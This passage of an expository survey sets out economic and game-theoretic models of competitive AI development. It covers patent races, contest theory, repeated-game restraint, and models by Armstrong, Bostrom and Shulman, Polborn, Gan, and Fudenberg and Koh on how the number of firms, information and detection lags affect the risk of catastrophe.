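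So the same two firms can race hard one year and much less the next, even if neither the prize nor their willingness to cooperate changes. An outsider who saw both slow down after one pulled ahead might mistake this for tacit coordination. The outsider could tell the two apart if the follower caught up, because firms in these races would then speed up again, while tacitly coordinating firms would keep holding back.

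### When another race follows

AI firms build one model after another, so winning one race also changes who is best placed to win the next. Vickers studies two firms that bid for a series of improved technologies and finds that the outcome depends on how they compete for customers.

Suppose the same two firms, which can make a product for 40 and for 55, bid for a technology that lowers the cost to 38 and then compete on price. If the low-cost firm wins, it can charge just under 55 and earn about 17 on each sale. If the high-cost firm wins, it earns only about 2 on each sale, because its rival can still sell at 40. The losing bidder earns nothing in either case, so the low-cost firm is willing to pay more for the technology, and its lead grows.

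Now suppose the firms compete on quantity, and the market price is 100 minus their combined sales. Winning instead of losing raises one period's profit by about 320 for the low-cost firm and 368 for the high-cost firm, so the high-cost firm bids more and takes the lead. If the technology lowered the cost to 30, the low-cost firm would again bid more, 725 against 667. Vickers similarly finds that the lead tends to alternate under quantity competition if each improvement is not too large. Fierce competition for customers can therefore help one firm build a lasting lead in technology, while milder competition tends to keep the firms close.

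*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, compared British industries between 1973 and 1994, measuring innovation by patents weighted by how often they were cited. Innovation was highest where competition for customers, measured by profit margins, was at an intermediate level. Their explanation depends on how close the firms are in technology. Suppose a leader earns 10, a laggard earns nothing, and two level firms earn 4 each. A level firm gains 6 by moving ahead, and a laggard gains 4 by catching up. If tougher competition lowers the profits of level firms to 1 each, moving ahead is worth 9 and catching up is worth only 1. Tougher competition therefore leads level firms to innovate more to escape it, but discourages laggards.

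The pattern in the data was stronger in industries where firms were neck and neck. This is better evidence for the role of closeness than the models alone, but patents cover only successful research that firms chose to patent. The model behind the explanation also assumes two firms in every industry and no entry, so it is of little help in predicting what happens when the number of firms changes.

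### How much firms spend on a prize

Contest theory measures the pressure to race by comparing what firms spend with what they hope to win. In the contest that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If firm *i* spends *x* and all the firms together spend *X*, its expected profit is

*V* × *x*/*X* − *x*.

One more dollar raises its chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*², and it keeps spending until that extra chance is worth exactly a dollar:

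*V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1.

When *n* identical firms all spend the same amount, *X* = *nx*. Substituting this gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² for each firm, and *X* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n* in total.

| Spending as a share of the prize | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, Tullock contest | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| All firms, Tullock contest | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Each firm, all-pay auction (expected) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
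| All firms, all-pay auction (expected) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With fewer firms, total spending is lower but each firm spends more. The same pattern holds in Loury's race, which is a Tullock contest when firms do not discount the future, with each extra unit of effort costing more than the last. Whether fewer firms make the race safer depends on the source of the danger. Three firms are safer than five if the danger grows with the industry's total research. But if it depends on how far the most advanced firm has gone, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Racing to Ruin*, the higher spending by each firm matters more than the lower total.

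In the *all-pay auction*, whoever spends most wins for certain, and the others still pay. No firm can settle on a fixed amount. If the amount is below the prize *V*, a rival can win by spending slightly more. If it equals *V*, the rival will spend nothing, and the first firm would do better to spend almost nothing too. In equilibrium the firms therefore choose at random, and with two firms, each is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and *V*. A firm that spends *x* then wins with probability *x*/*V*, so its expected profit is *V* × *x*/*V* − *x*, which is zero. Each firm spends *V*/2 on average, so their combined spending averages *V* and exceeds it half the time.

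In an all-pay auction, expected total spending stays the same as more firms enter. Two firms are enough to bring it up to the full value of the prize, whereas in a Tullock contest two firms spend half that much in total. The contests differ in how reliably extra effort decides the winner. A more general version raises each firm's spending to a power *m* before calculating the shares, and equilibrium spending becomes *m*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² per firm. Tullock's contest has *m* = 1. With two firms and *m* = 2, each spends half the prize, which gives the same total as the all-pay auction. If an AI firm could reliably take the lead by buying more chips, having only a few firms would therefore do little to limit spending in a race. If progress depends heavily on luck, firms would compete less hard for a prize of the same size.

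Firms also spend more in contests when they are closely matched. If two firms each value the prize at *V*, they spend a total of 0.50*V* in a Tullock contest. If one of them values it at only half as much, the total falls to 0.33*V*, a larger drop than the lower average value would cause by itself. The firm with less to gain cuts its spending by more than half, and the other also spends less because it needs less to stay ahead.

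The gap between first place and second matters as much as the size of the prize. If the winner of a two-firm Tullock contest gets *V* and the loser gets *L*, each firm spends (*V* − *L*)/4. Raising *L* from zero to 60 percent of *V* reduces each firm's spending from 0.25*V* to 0.10*V*. But sharing a fixed total among the places does not always reduce effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) find in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* that giving everything to the winner produces the most effort when extreme luck is rare, but sharing the prize produces more when extreme luck is common. This is probably because a huge stroke of luck then usually decides first place, so effort does more to keep a firm out of last place than to put it first. Ryvkin and Drugov (2019) show in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments* that the effect of adding rivals also depends on how luck is distributed.

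Some of this spending is wasted because rivals pay for the same research, but customers and other firms also benefit from inventions. In a survey of competition and research, the economist Richard Gilbert notes that studies find research has a higher return for society than for the firms that pay for it. Racing could therefore bring total research closer to the level that is best for society, if disaster risk were low enough to ignore.

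### A prize inside the repeated game

Patent-race theory usually leaves out what firms could earn by not racing, and repeated-game theory usually leaves out a prize that ends the rivalry. The example below includes both. Its numbers are invented, and it is not taken from a published model.

Each firm earns a profit of π = 1 per period while all hold back and 0.5 while all race. A firm that starts racing alone earns an extra *d* = 0.5 for one period, after which the others notice and race too. Each racing firm has a chance *q* of 5 percent per period of winning a prize *W*. Only one firm can win, which ends the game and leaves the others with nothing. The discount factor δ is 0.9. Without the prize, the critical discount factor would be 0.5, so the firms could easily hold back.

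Once all *n* firms are racing, the race is worth *U* to each of them. This is the sum of the current period's profit, the chance of the prize, and the value of still racing next period if nobody has won:

*U* = 0.5 + *qW* + (1 − *nq*)δ*U*.

For three firms this gives *U* = (0.5 + 0.05*W*)/0.235. A firm will hold back if

π/(1 − δ) ≥ π + *d* + *qW* + (1 − *q*)δ*U*.

The left side, the value of holding back forever, is 10. The right side, the value of defecting, is 3.32 + 0.232*W*. Restraint can therefore last only if *W* is at most about 29, roughly three times what a firm would earn by holding back forever.

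A larger prize works against restraint in two ways. It raises the gain from defecting, because the defector has one period in which it alone can win. It also weakens the punishment, because the race that follows gives the defector a chance of the prize in every later period. Each extra unit of *W* adds 0.05 to the value of defecting through the head start and 0.18 through the later race, so the weaker punishment accounts for almost four-fifths of the increase. Even if the others noticed a defection so soon that the head start brought almost nothing, a large enough prize would still make the firm willing to start a race.

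When the prize is between 29 and 37, all three firms would earn more by holding back together than by racing, but none can trust the others to hold back. When the prize is above 37, each firm expects to earn more by racing than by holding back together, as in the game of Deadlock.

The effect of the number of firms depends on how their profits change when another joins. The table gives the largest prize at which restraint can last under three assumptions.

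| Largest prize consistent with restraint | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm earns 1 under restraint | 23 | 29 | 40 |
| The industry earns 3 under restraint, shared equally | 34 | 29 | 24 |
| The same, but a defector takes the whole 3 for one period | 31 | 22 | 12 |

In the first row, restraint is easier to sustain with more firms. Each firm's profit under restraint stays the same, but a firm racing four rivals is much more likely to lose the prize than a firm racing one. Racing is therefore worth less, which makes the threat of a race a stronger deterrent. In the second row, the firms share a fixed profit, and the example scales the profit from racing and the extra profit from defecting in the same proportion. Under restraint, each firm earns 0.6 when there are five firms and 1.5 when there are two. A firm in the larger group is still less likely to win a race,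 but it has so much less to lose by starting one that restraint breaks down at a smaller prize.

Markets do not usually grow in proportion to the number of sellers, so the second row is the more natural assumption. The third row also assumes, as in price competition, that a defector can briefly take every customer, which makes the advantage of having few firms much larger. The first row would fit AI better if each new firm brought its own customers, for example by serving a different country or industry.

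In the same example, with three firms earning 1 each, lengthening the detection lag from one period to four lowers the largest tolerable prize from 29 to 15. Reducing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 instead lowers it from 29 to 14. Dividing the same total prize equally among the three firms raises the limit only from 29 to 34. Sharing removes most of the advantage of winning alone, but the race as a whole remains just as valuable, so the punishment is still mild.

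A clear leader is again the hardest firm to deter. Suppose one firm has a 10 percent chance of winning in each period of a race and the other two have 2.5 percent each, so the prize arrives as quickly as before. The two weaker firms would hold back for any prize up to 56, but the leader only for a prize up to 15. If the weaker firms would give up once the leader started racing, as patent-race models predict for clear laggards, the leader's limit falls to 12, because it would then have no competition for the prize.

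## One-shot models of AI races: the number of firms and what they know

In a one-shot model of an AI race, each firm chooses once between speed and safety. No firm can retaliate against another's choice, so only the danger of a disaster can restrain them. Researchers use these models to study how much that danger slows firms down, but their results conflict on how the effect depends on the number of rivals and on what each firm knows about the others.

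### Skill and corner-cutting

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams, which could be firms, competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's own *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone, whatever precautions the losers took.

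A firm gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, but for firms it can also stand for the prize structure. When *e* is 0, losing to a rival is as good as winning, and when *e* is 1, it is as bad as a disaster. The other important parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a firm's score, which is enough to make up for any gap in capability if μ is 1, but only a fifth of the largest possible gap if μ is 5.

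Suppose first that no firm knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a firm lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, because the firm gets *s* instead of (1 − *e*)*s*. The cut costs the firm ε if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, so each firm chooses

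*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Doubling either the number of firms or the enmity halves this safety level, unless it was at the maximum.

If each firm knows only its own capability, it chooses safety *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so less capable firms take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second firm. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. The second firm could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but would then have about a 20 percent chance of a payoff of 1. Letting the leader win gives the second firm a 40 percent chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is worth the same, so it has no reason to overtake.

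The table applies these formulas with enmity of 0.5.

| Chance of disaster | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, firms know no one's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| μ = 1, each knows only its own | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| μ = 1, each knows everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| μ = 5, firms know no one's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| μ = 5, each knows only its own | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
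| μ = 5, each knows everyone's | 10% | 14% | 22% |

Adding firms usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when capability matters a lot and each firm knows only its own. With μ at 5, a firm cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5 in a race of two, or below 3 in a race of five. Each firm in the larger race is therefore more likely to cut corners. But a firm that cuts corners wins only if all its rivals are weak too, and five firms are rarely all weak. With enmity at 0.5, five firms are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8.

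More enmity always makes the race more dangerous in this model, unless the risk is already zero. If three firms know everyone's capability and μ is 5, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 14 to 26 percent.

### When it helps to know a rival's capability

In the table, the risk is lowest when firms know no one's capability, including their own. Firms usually have some idea of their own, so it is more practical to compare firms that know only their own capability with firms that know everyone's. Public knowledge lowers the risk when μ is 1 and raises it when μ is 5. Only weak firms gamble when capabilities are secret, but when they are public, even a very strong firm gambles if its nearest rival is close behind, while a firm with a clear lead can play it safe.

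Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the answer also depends on luck. Their model has two states and drops the assumption that the higher score always wins. A lead instead multiplies a state's odds of winning by an amount that grows with *m*, the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and 88 percent if *m* is 20.

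Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous because a small cut in safety is more likely to change who wins. In an example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, publishing capabilities makes the race safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. This added danger eventually shrinks as *m* rises. If the higher score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or private.

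Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with cases from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States could see that it was close behind, and it launched its own satellite within four months. In the missile race at the same time, American officials lacked reliable information and believed they were far behind. They built missiles quickly, and learned in 1961 that they had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. The paper's few chosen cases show how the mechanism might work, but they do not test it, and none involves firms.

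Emery-Xu and colleagues write that decisiveness is likely to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Much of frontier AI development fits that description, so publishing capabilities could make closely matched AI firms less careful. But knowing how capable a rival is differs from seeing its decision to speed up, and in repeated-game theory, sustaining restraint depends on seeing that decision.

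### The critical number of firms

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a firm never expects to do worse than it would after a disaster, so it has no reason to wish that nobody would win the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for firms that do wish this. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival.

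In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed, so the industry moves faster and spends less on safety. AGI arrives sooner, and a disaster is more likely when it does. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but all the firms keep racing.

An invented example shows why firms don't stop racing. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first, coming second is worth nothing, and a disaster costs every firm 100, whoever causes it. If the chance of disaster is 60 percent, winning is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it, a firm's expected payoff is −60 even if the firm has dropped out, so it does better by trying to win. Winning has a negative expected value once the risk passes 50 percent. If the risk is 45 percent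 with three firms and 55 percent with four, adding the fourth firm makes the expected value of winning negative.

Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where he is dean, that this could explain why AI firms ask for regulation while investing billions. A common rule would free each firm from the pressure to match its rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model. It uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which firms invest as fast as possible despite expecting a loss.

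When each firm gets more resources, such as chips, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster when it arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, the risk can fall because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, while above it the risk can rise. A limit on chips could therefore slow a race between two or three firms but leave each firm with less to spend on safety.

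An additional competitor need not be dangerous if it behaves differently from the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve the outcome, both by offering a safer route to AGI and by encouraging private firms to take more care.

### Why two rivals can be the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches the opposite result about the number of players. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The players then compete in a Tullock contest, in which the exponent α determines how much a stronger technology improves a player's odds of winning. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe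 is worth −1.

The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player adopts, so a player that is more careful than its rivals lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions to match those of the most reckless player, which is the one that values winning most. That player's preferences alone determine how much danger everyone accepts.

If each further loosening adds the same amount to the risk, Polborn's formula for the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

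1 / [1 + *n*²(1 + π/*n*) / ((*n* − 1)απ)].

If π = 0.1, winning matters only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and if α = 30, a technology 3 percent stronger beats a single rival 71 percent of the time. With these values and two players, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent, and each player expects a payoff of about −0.39, compared with 0.05 under complete safety. The chance of catastrophe would be 27 percent if both players valued winning at only 0.05, but 42 percent if even one of them valued it at 0.1.

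A single developer would be safer than two rivals, but in this model adding a third rival also improves safety. The formula gives 42 percent for two players, 39 for three and 32 for five. However, it considers only small changes in restrictions, and with three or more players a larger change can still benefit a player. Ruling out those larger changes as well raises the figures to 40 percent for three players and 38 for five. Adding rivals still improves safety, but much less than the formula implies.

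These are also the best outcomes the players can reach. All players being completely reckless is always an equilibrium too, just as mutual racing is in the stag hunt.

### Where the disagreement about numbers comes from

The models differ in how an extra rival changes what a firm gains and risks by cutting safety a little further. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race where no firm knows any firm's capabilities, the cut improves a firm's chance of winning by the same amount whether there are two firms or five, for a given level of safety. But the firm bears the added danger only if it wins, and its chance of winning falls from 1/2 with two firms to 1/5 with five, so the expected harm to each firm from the cut is smaller.

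In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restrictions more than everyone else faces the full extra danger whether or not it wins, so this downside hardly changes with the number of rivals. The benefit of loosening shrinks as rivals are added, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat four rivals than one. This benefit falls in the same proportion as each firm's spending does in an ordinary Tullock contest.

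Polborn's result also requires that losing the race be much better than a catastrophe. He assumes that π is at most 1, which in Armstrong and colleagues' terms means enmity of at most 0.5. If a firm counts only its own profits, the runner-up must therefore earn at least half as much as the winner. With enmity of 0.9 and α = 1, his formula gives a risk of 29 percent for two firms, 33 percent for three and 34 percent for five. So even in Polborn's model, a third firm makes a race more dangerous if the winner takes most of the reward.

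His assumption of one threshold for everyone also implies that five firms with the same restrictions are no more dangerous than one. If each firm's technology could fail independently, with a 10 percent chance each, the risk would be 19 percent for two firms and 41 percent for five. Five firms would each have to cut their own risk to about 4 percent to bring the combined risk down to 19 percent. Competitors also have less incentive to be careful when the danger depends on everyone's precautions rather than only the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, both choose up to 45 percent less safety if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's than if only the winner's count.

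A race can become more dangerous even while every firm in it becomes more careful. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. In the first version of the model, the danger from the whole industry at any given share is the same however many labs there are, so each lab contributes less of it when another joins. Going from two labs to three to four then raises the share from 11 to 50 to 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 to 81 percent. In the second version, each lab adds a fixed amount of danger of its own. The incentive to race is then strongest with three labs and weakens with a fourth and fifth, but total risk still rises because there are more labs. Gan set the numbers to fit an illustrative scenario with a 75 percent risk for three labs, so only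 the direction of the changes is informative.

The number of firms therefore matters less than where a new frontier firm gets its resources and what risks it adds. If it takes chips and researchers from the others, the situation resembles the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, and the race becomes more dangerous. If it brings its own, the outcome depends on whether its models add a separate source of danger. Separate sources seem more plausible for AI, since firms use different training methods and security measures, although a flaw common to all their methods would be closer to Polborn's single threshold.

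### When one firm slows down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go more slowly itself. The rivals can then spend more on safety without falling as far behind, and all the firms may end up better off. The commitment has to be binding, because the first firm would gain by speeding up again once the others have slowed down.

In Gan's model, rivals do not always slow down when one lab does. If one lab slows slightly, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But each extra month of lead can also become more valuable to them. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize relative to what a lab keeps whether or not it wins. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the other two slow down only if the prize is more than three times what a lab keeps regardless, and with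 five, the others do so only if it is more than fifteen times that amount. Otherwise they speed up. A pledge by one firm is therefore most likely to spread in a very small group with a large prize, but according to repeated-game theory, the temptation to break the pledge should also be strong under those conditions.

In Gan's model, the labs would all slow down if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would be fully exposed to the danger its research added to. In his illustration, the period from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists would last 69 months instead of 18. The labs would have to share the technology itself, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, firms with public information only learn how far apart they are. Gan notes that labs actually publish after a delay and keep some research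 private, so part of the incentive to race would remain.

### What a single choice leaves out

These games end after one move, so a firm that learns it has a close rival can use that knowledge only to decide how far to cut safety, not to retaliate. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave longer races to future research and note that information can make everyone better off when states base their choices on each other's behaviour.

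The commitments above also lack reciprocity, because a firm in a one-shot model can promise to be slow but cannot offer to stay slow only as long as its rivals do. It therefore cannot limit what it loses if they refuse. Letting firms adjust their speed over time can reverse the outcome between close rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment, and both can pause in equilibrium when they are level and not too far ahead of safety research. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot model, level firms with public capabilities abandon all precautions.

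A firm may also pause to learn from a rival's experience with its own system. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that this motive can make firms wait too long to deploy AI, while the advantage of moving first can push them to deploy too early. Two firms waiting to learn from each other would appear to be coordinating, but one would deploy as soon as it saw the other's results. Rivals can also learn from the pause itself, since a firm that suddenly stops training may have discovered a danger that their own models share.

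## Dynamic models in which AI firms watch and answer each other

In a dynamic model of a race, firms choose their speed repeatedly and can respond to what the others have done so far. Fudenberg and Koh present two such models of AI development. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can never start again, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume. Both models combine the lasting lead of a patent race with the responses of a repeated game.

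### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms start with the same technology and develop it at the same fixed speed, so how far a firm gets depends only on when it stops. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The *hazard*, or risk of disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone, and it falls to zero once both have stopped. At a hazard of 0.2, the chance of a disaster in the next 0.1 units of time is about 2 percent.

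Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At some level of technology, a firm whose rival has just stopped would stop too, because pulling further ahead would no longer be worth the danger. A firm that reaches this level knows its rival will follow if it stops, so it has no reason to go on. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes past this ceiling. There is also a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress.

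The ceiling can be far beyond the point where the firms would stop if they decided together. In one example, each firm's share of the market depends on its lead, and γ measures how strongly. The firms always split the market equally if γ is 0, while a firm one unit ahead gets 73 percent if γ is 1. Better technology also makes the market more valuable to the firm that has it, at rate β. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ.

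A firm that edges ahead of a level rival raises its profit at rate β through the more valuable market and at rate γ/2 through its larger share. It is willing to stop once the hazard reaches the sum of the two, which puts the ceiling at

(1/κ) × log[(β + γ/2)/λ₀].

Two firms deciding together would leave out γ/2, because neither gains any share when both advance. The table uses β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2.

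| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the firms would stop if they decided together | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Floor | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Ceiling | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Chance of disaster by the ceiling | 22% | 78% | 94% |

With γ at 1, both firms would prefer to stop at 1.0, but if one stopped there, the other would continue to about 2.3 and take 79 percent of the market. Fudenberg and Koh show that either both firms go to the ceiling, or one stops first and the other stops later, still below the ceiling. In an equilibrium they calculate, where one firm is designated to stop first, both firms go to the ceiling unless γ is above about 1.8.

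Perfect observation therefore guarantees that the race ends, but the prize structure determines how much danger the firms accept first. How strongly market share depends on relative position matters less in another of the paper's examples, where better technology only lowers costs and the firms compete on quantity. With a constant hazard of 0.5, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59. A larger market makes these firms stop sooner, because a firm with wide margins gains proportionally less from further cost cuts.

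Fudenberg and Koh note that the backward reasoning also works for more than two firms. In the market-share example, γ/2 becomes γ(1 − 1/*n*), since each of *n* evenly matched firms can take share from all the others. With γ at 1, the ceiling rises from 3.5 for two firms to 3.9 for three and 4.3 for five, and the chance of disaster by the ceiling rises from 78 percent to 85 and 89 percent. Adding firms makes the outcome worse, but going from two to five does less harm than raising γ from 0 to 1.

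### When news of a stop travels slowly

A firm may not learn at once that its rival has stopped development. During this detection lag, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because the other firm is still developing. A firm that sees no sign of a stop also cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped unnoticed.

Fudenberg and Koh study this with a constant hazard of 1. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 as its own technology advances and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 as its rival's does. The discount rate is 0.1, so profit one unit of time away counts about 0.90 times as much as profit now. If the firms observed each other perfectly, both would stop immediately. If the average detection lag is more than 15 units of time, racing forever, which makes disaster certain, is also an equilibrium. If the firms are less patient, with a discount rate of 1, this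 threshold falls to 1.5 units.

With shorter detection lags, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second. The second firm can keep advancing until it learns that the first has stopped, while the first has to wait without knowing when its rival will follow. Both therefore continue past the ceiling, hoping the other will stop first. The advantage of stopping second lasts only as long as the lag, but both firms risk disaster for as long as they hold out. The expected overshoot is therefore small when detection is fast, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

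### Trust in the rival

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though a firm that saw no danger would behave the same way. The table gives a firm's payoffs in the example above when the average lag is two units, as multiples of its current profit per unit of time.

| | Rival is rational | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
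| Stop now, when a rational rival would also stop now | 10.0 | 0.74 |
| Wait for proof, when a rational rival would stop now | 5.5 | 1.18 |
| Stop first, when a rational rival would follow on finding out | 3.2 | 0.74 |
| Race forever, when a rational rival would do the same | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival is rational. Compared with waiting for proof, stopping together gains about 4.5 if the rival is rational and loses 0.44 if the rival never stops, so stopping together is better when *p* is above about 9 percent. Compared with racing forever, stopping first gains about 2.1 if the rival is rational and loses the same 0.44 if the rival never stops, so stopping first is better when *p* is above about 17 percent.

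If trust is below 9 percent, every equilibrium therefore ends in disaster, even when both firms are in fact rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may both stop immediately or both race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because either firm would gain by stopping first. Rational firms may still randomize over whether to stop, but the chance that neither ever stops falls quickly as trust rises. At 50 percent trust, that chance is at most about 4 percent.

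These thresholds are low because racing in this example is so dangerous that a firm gives up little by stopping. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium would end in disaster unless trust exceeded about 38 percent.

Faster detection usually encourages restraint, but at intermediate levels of trust it can eliminate restraint before becoming fast enough to restore it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational (odds of 0.09). If the average detection lag is longer than 2.3 units of time, both firms can stop immediately in equilibrium, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If the lag is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting is safe enough that each firm prefers to let the other stop first and then confirm it, so neither stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster.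 Below 0.56 units, a rational rival would follow so quickly that a firm is willing to stop first.

Better monitoring of AI firms could therefore backfire if it made waiting attractive but was too slow to reward the firm that stopped first. Monitoring also can't fully replace trust, because even with instant detection, a firm in this example will stop first only if it thinks its rival is at least 5 percent likely to be rational.

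### When firms can pause and resume

When stopping is permanent, firms can't use the retaliation that sustains restraint in a repeated game. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of doing so might support stopping well before the ceiling or sustain a race beyond it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can resume, and the danger depends on the state of safety research as well as the firms' capabilities.

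Each of two firms can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. There is a hazard only while the more capable firm is above the level safety research has reached, so if firms pause above that level, the hazard continues until safety research catches up. Pacing means staying at that level by advancing at speed *g*. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β (not the β in the market-share example).

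The condition for pacing is simplest when the hazard is constant at λ above the safety level. Two level firms that pace have profits growing at *g*(α − β) and face no danger. If they race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster ends them. With a discount rate of *r*, each unit of current profit is then worth

1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)] if they pace, and

1/[*r* + λ − (α − β)] if they race.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). The right side is the extra growth in each firm's profit when both race instead of pacing. For example, if racing made profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster, the firms would prefer pacing only if racing also carried a hazard of about 20 percent a year. This is a demanding condition for firms that count only their own profits.

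A second cutoff determines whether racing is also an equilibrium. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. By slowing to speed *g* until the rival catches up, the leader can stay at the safety level and avoid the hazard, but it gives up growth at rate (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard is greater than that rate, the leader does better by slowing down even though the rival will not reciprocate, so it is not an equilibrium for both firms to always race.

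With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below a hazard of 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but lasting pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but racing in all circumstances is not. When the hazard grows with the distance above the safety level, the same cutoffs apply to the *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety level worth the same as it is under the growing hazard.

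These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. Fudenberg and Koh show that trigger strategies, which depend on past behaviour, have the same lower cutoff whenever mutual racing is a credible threat. If the firms are also impatient enough, racing is the only outcome below that cutoff, whatever strategies they use. Above it, trigger strategies can sometimes do better than pacing. In one case, a firm's discounted profit rises while it develops above the safety level, and the firms earn more by taking turns to develop than by pacing together.

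Between the cutoffs, whether a firm gains by slowing down depends on how its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 in which a leader slows to the pace of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps to that pace too, the danger ends permanently. If the rival always races, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. Slowing down alone lowers the leader's payoff by less than 2 percent, but that is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

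Whether two firms pace or race can also depend on how early they begin, because firms that begin late may already be too far ahead of safety research to wait for it. In the example with α = 2, *r* = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.7, two level firms prefer pausing to racing only if safety research can catch up within about 0.07 units of time. If the wait is longer, the danger and lost growth during the pause outweigh the benefit of the safe period afterwards.

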